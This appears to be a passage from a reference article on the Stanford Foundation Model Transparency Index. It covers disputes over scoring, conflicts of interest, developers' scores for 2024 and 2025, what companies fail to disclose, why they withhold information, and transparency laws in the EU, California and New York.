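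The team responded to the complaint about unsuitable questions by saying that open developers can state what they do and don't monitor, and that a developer would earn points for disclosing that it does not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything they might one day be asked about. The index has covered only companies from the start, so universities and non-profit organizations don't face such questions. But the team scored BLOOMZ as Hugging Face's flagship, so a research project could still be judged as a product. The team later included Lambert, one of the critics, among the outside reviewers of the 2025 indicators.

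### Conflicts of interest

Both sides of the BLOOMZ dispute had ties to the project. The critics say they worked on BLOOMZ or belong to institutions that did. Rishi Bommasani and Shayne Longpre of the index team had contributed to BLOOM, the model BLOOMZ is derived from.

The team also declares its members' links to the companies it scores. Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024, and Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020. Percy Liang was a postdoctoral researcher at Google until 2012 and a consultant to Microsoft until May 2023. He also co-founded Together AI, which the index does not score, in July 2022. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the third edition came out. Wan and colleagues state that the scores were final by then, that Klyman had no further part in the project, and that Bommasani reviewed his contributions.

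The Stanford center and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM received the highest score of 2025. Wan and colleagues say these partnerships did not affect the results. Readers can partly check this using the disclosures the team publishes behind the scores, but they cannot tell from those whether the partnerships influenced the choice of indicators.

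## What three editions found, and how far the scores can be compared

The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, while the top score rose from 54 to 85 to 95. Each average covers a different set of companies, and the 2025 average also uses different criteria. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the 2025 average as a fall in transparency, though it mentions that the criteria changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, repeats the finding.

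The table gives the 2025 scores, with the 2024 scores of the nine developers that appear in both editions.

| Developer | Flagship model in 2025 | Weights | Report written by | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | open | company | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | closed | company | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | open | company | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | closed | index team | 51 | 46 |
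| Google | Gemini 2.5 | closed | company | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | closed | company | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | closed | company | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | open | index team | – | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | open | company | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | open | index team | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | closed | index team | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | closed | index team | – | 14 |
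| xAI | Grok 3 | closed | index team | – | 14 |

One passage in the preprint by Wan and colleagues lists Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but only the scores above produce the published average. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

### What companies still don't disclose

Companies have scored poorly on training data in every edition. In 2025, five indicators covered the properties of the data, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight of the 13 companies met none of them. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licensed, although the press has reported many licensing deals.

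Companies averaged 26% on computing power, but IBM and Writer met all nine indicators, while the other eleven companies earned 12 of the 99 points available to them. Ten companies disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water. Meta put the emissions from training Llama 4 at 1,999 tonnes based on the electricity grids where it trained the model, and at zero after counting its purchases of renewable power. Comparing companies' emissions would require knowing which method each had used.

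Companies disclosed almost as little about what happens after release. They met 25% of the indicators on usage data and 29% of those on impact, which cover who uses the model and in which products. No company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model.

Companies disclosed more about tests of their models' abilities, whose results help sell the models. Twelve of the 13 published such results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to rerun the tests. Four reported the results of risk tests when they released their models. No developer disclosed train-test overlap, or how much of a test was already in the training data. A model can memorize answers from its training data, so without this information outsiders can't tell how far a high score reflects ability.

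Companies that released their models' weights did not always disclose much else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released theirs but scored between 26 and 32. The five open-weight developers averaged 50 and the eight others 35, but without IBM the open-weight average drops to 39. IBM was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to give outside parties such as auditors access to it.

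### Did transparency fall?

The nine developers scored in both years allow a fairer comparison than the full averages. This is this reference's own calculation, with the companies in the order of the table:

2024: (64 + 56 + 75 + 51 + 47 + 41 + 49 + 60 + 55) ÷ 9 = 498 ÷ 9 = 55.3

2025: (95 + 72 + 66 + 46 + 41 + 39 + 35 + 31 + 18) ÷ 9 = 443 ÷ 9 = 49.2

Among the nine developers scored in both 2024 and 2025, the mean fell by about 6 points. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other seven lost between 2 and 37 points each. The other 11 points of the 17-point fall in the overall mean come from the change of companies. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63, and the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

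Even the 6 points may not reflect a change in behaviour, because the 2025 redesign made some criteria stricter and others easier. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules, so the net effect is unknown.

Scores also depend on who wrote the report. In 2025, the reports that companies wrote averaged 54 and those the index team wrote averaged 25. On 59% of the upstream indicators, such as the one on the organization chart, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the seven companies that wrote their own in both years, the mean fell only from 56.0 to 54.1.

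The missing reports may explain only part of the gap. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own and averaged 36.5, well below Anthropic's 46. Wan and colleagues also looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as the model's weights or its terms of use, where a company gains little by writing its own report. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. So the companies that declined to write reports seem to have been somewhat less open anyway.

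The six companies in all three editions averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in the third edition. The 2023 and 2024 scores are also hard to compare. The questions were identical, but the team searched for the information itself in 2023 and asked companies for it in 2024, which alone could raise scores.

Individual answers are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had disclosed that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), along with figures for computation, energy and carbon, but it gave none of these for its 2025 model. Meta had listed the kinds of request that Llama 2 should refuse, but published no such list for Llama 4. Anyone could download Mistral's 2024 flagship model, but its 2025 flagship was closed, and the company's upstream score fell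 from 15 points to zero.

These companies disclosed less about newer models, some of which were more valuable commercially, but did not retract what they had already published. People trying to understand the models now in use still have less information. A yes-or-no score would not capture Google's delay in publishing the documentation for Gemini 2.5, which was so long that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments.

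Companies also became less willing to take part. Bommasani and colleagues report that 30% of the companies they contacted in 2025 agreed to write reports, down from 74% in 2024. The team contacted four more companies than in 2024 but received half as many reports, all from companies that had written one before. Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, declined. One company argued that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for firms that sell to other businesses, yet the four scored companies with that business model (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68.

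Most of the companies that can be followed from 2024 to 2025 became less forthcoming, while IBM and Writer became more so. The 17-point drop in the average score greatly overstates the change among these companies.

### Does the index change behaviour?

The best evidence that the index makes companies more transparent comes from 2024. All eight developers that were included in both of the first two editions raised their scores, by 19 points on average. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounted for much of the gain. For AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha, new information accounted for about half their points. Bommasani and colleagues conclude in the 2024 paper that the index likely contributed to the improvement.

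The index almost certainly prompted some of those disclosures, since companies made them in answer to its questions. But the questionnaire was voluntary, and five of the 19 companies contacted did not complete it. Some of the new information was modest, such as several companies' clarification that they had not used human labour to create training data. Gains in score varied widely, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 points and OpenAI gaining one.

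To show that the index had a lasting effect, researchers would need to know what companies would have done without it. Bommasani and colleagues point to a face recognition study by Raji and Buolamwini that had a rough comparison group. An earlier audit had found that three companies' systems worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, those three had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two companies that the audit had not covered still had large ones.

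In 2025, the nine returning companies averaged 49.2 and the four newcomers 21.5. All nine had once agreed to write a report and none of the newcomers did, so willingness to disclose may explain the difference better than exposure to the index.

The index clearly shaped how IBM presented its information, since IBM's report follows the format of the team's sample answers on almost every indicator. Wan and colleagues also credit the index with new disclosures about how companies protect model weights from theft. An earlier study checked 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would secure their weights, and found that 11 had published nothing about their measures by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described theirs. The two groups of companies differ, so these figures don't measure the size of the effect.

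The index seems to have most influence on companies that already have a reason to disclose. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know about the model's data and testing. IBM advertises Granite on these grounds. Meta, whose score fell by 29 points, may have less reason to disclose, since an ordinary user of its chatbot has little use for a list of data sources.

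### Why companies stay silent

Companies that withhold information most often say that it is a trade secret. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said that the information was proprietary and that the company was protecting its competitive position. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic got no point for the indicator on payments for licensed data, because it didn't claim that its contracts forbade disclosure. Anthropic also objected that naming its licensors would not necessarily make its development more responsible. That may be true, but writers would still have an interest in knowing whether a publisher had sold their work.

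Google gave more specific reasons. It warned that attackers who know where training data comes from could plant harmful material there, an attack called data poisoning. It also said that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact. That is a fair reason to compare figures cautiously, but IBM and Writer published theirs.

The team suggests lawsuits as another reason. A company that lists its training data may give copyright holders evidence against it, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Publishing the results of risk tests could also help people who sue over harm from a model. The companies themselves did not give these reasons.

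In answer to the general case for secrecy, Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure is largely a matter of choice, since IBM earned every upstream point while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. But IBM had less to protect. It put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own model at $7–8 million. The developers believed to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it, as one would expect if the secrets were valuable. IBM's example shows that a company can survive full disclosure of a small model, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI or Google would lose.

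Wan and colleagues have a better answer to concerns about security. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both described how they protect their model weights from theft in enough detail to earn the point. The team thinks companies can disclose these protections with little or no loss of security.

### What the law makes public

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the EU's AI Office. This requirement took effect in August 2025, and penalties have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. The requirement applies whether or not a developer has signed the Code of Practice, which Bommasani helped write as a voluntary guide to complying with the Act.

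The Act requires developers to publish little else. They must give technical documentation to the AI Office on request, and other information to businesses that build on their models. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document. Signatories scored about 11 points higher on average than non-signatories in the 2025 index, but Wan and colleagues think the Code came too late to have affected the scores. Mistral, the only scored company based in the EU, signed the Code and scored 18.

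California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and assessments of the risks from models they use internally.

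The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check what they say. These checks address a weakness of the index, which usually has to rely on developers' unverified statements.

New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). As in California, the incident reports go to the state rather than the public. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to publish how much energy they used or how many people use their models.

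Wan and colleagues had matched their indicators to the EU's template for training-data summaries, and expected those summaries to raise scores in a 2026 edition. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December of that year.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is a newer assessment that covers some of the same topics. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how 13 organizations document the effects of their models after release. The report grades progress in words instead of points, so its results can't extend the index's trend.

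Partnership on AI's findings on usage are more encouraging than the 2025 scores. It judges that the leading organizations made significant progress between 2025 and 2026, and that the public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. It also finds that companies hosting their own services can study usage without compromising privacy. Anthropic had already done so by the 2025 index, analyzing a million conversations. This is harder for developers of open-weight models, who can't see what people do with downloaded copies. That only partly excuses DeepSeek and Alibaba, which earned no points for usage data even though they also run their own services.

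Partnership on AI found much less progress on harm. Companies report the child sexual abuse material they detect, but the public can't tell how common other kinds of misuse are or how often serious incidents happen. It also warns that under voluntary commitments and recent laws, information is increasingly shared privately, so a regulator may learn about an incident that a hospital or school choosing a model doesn't hear about.
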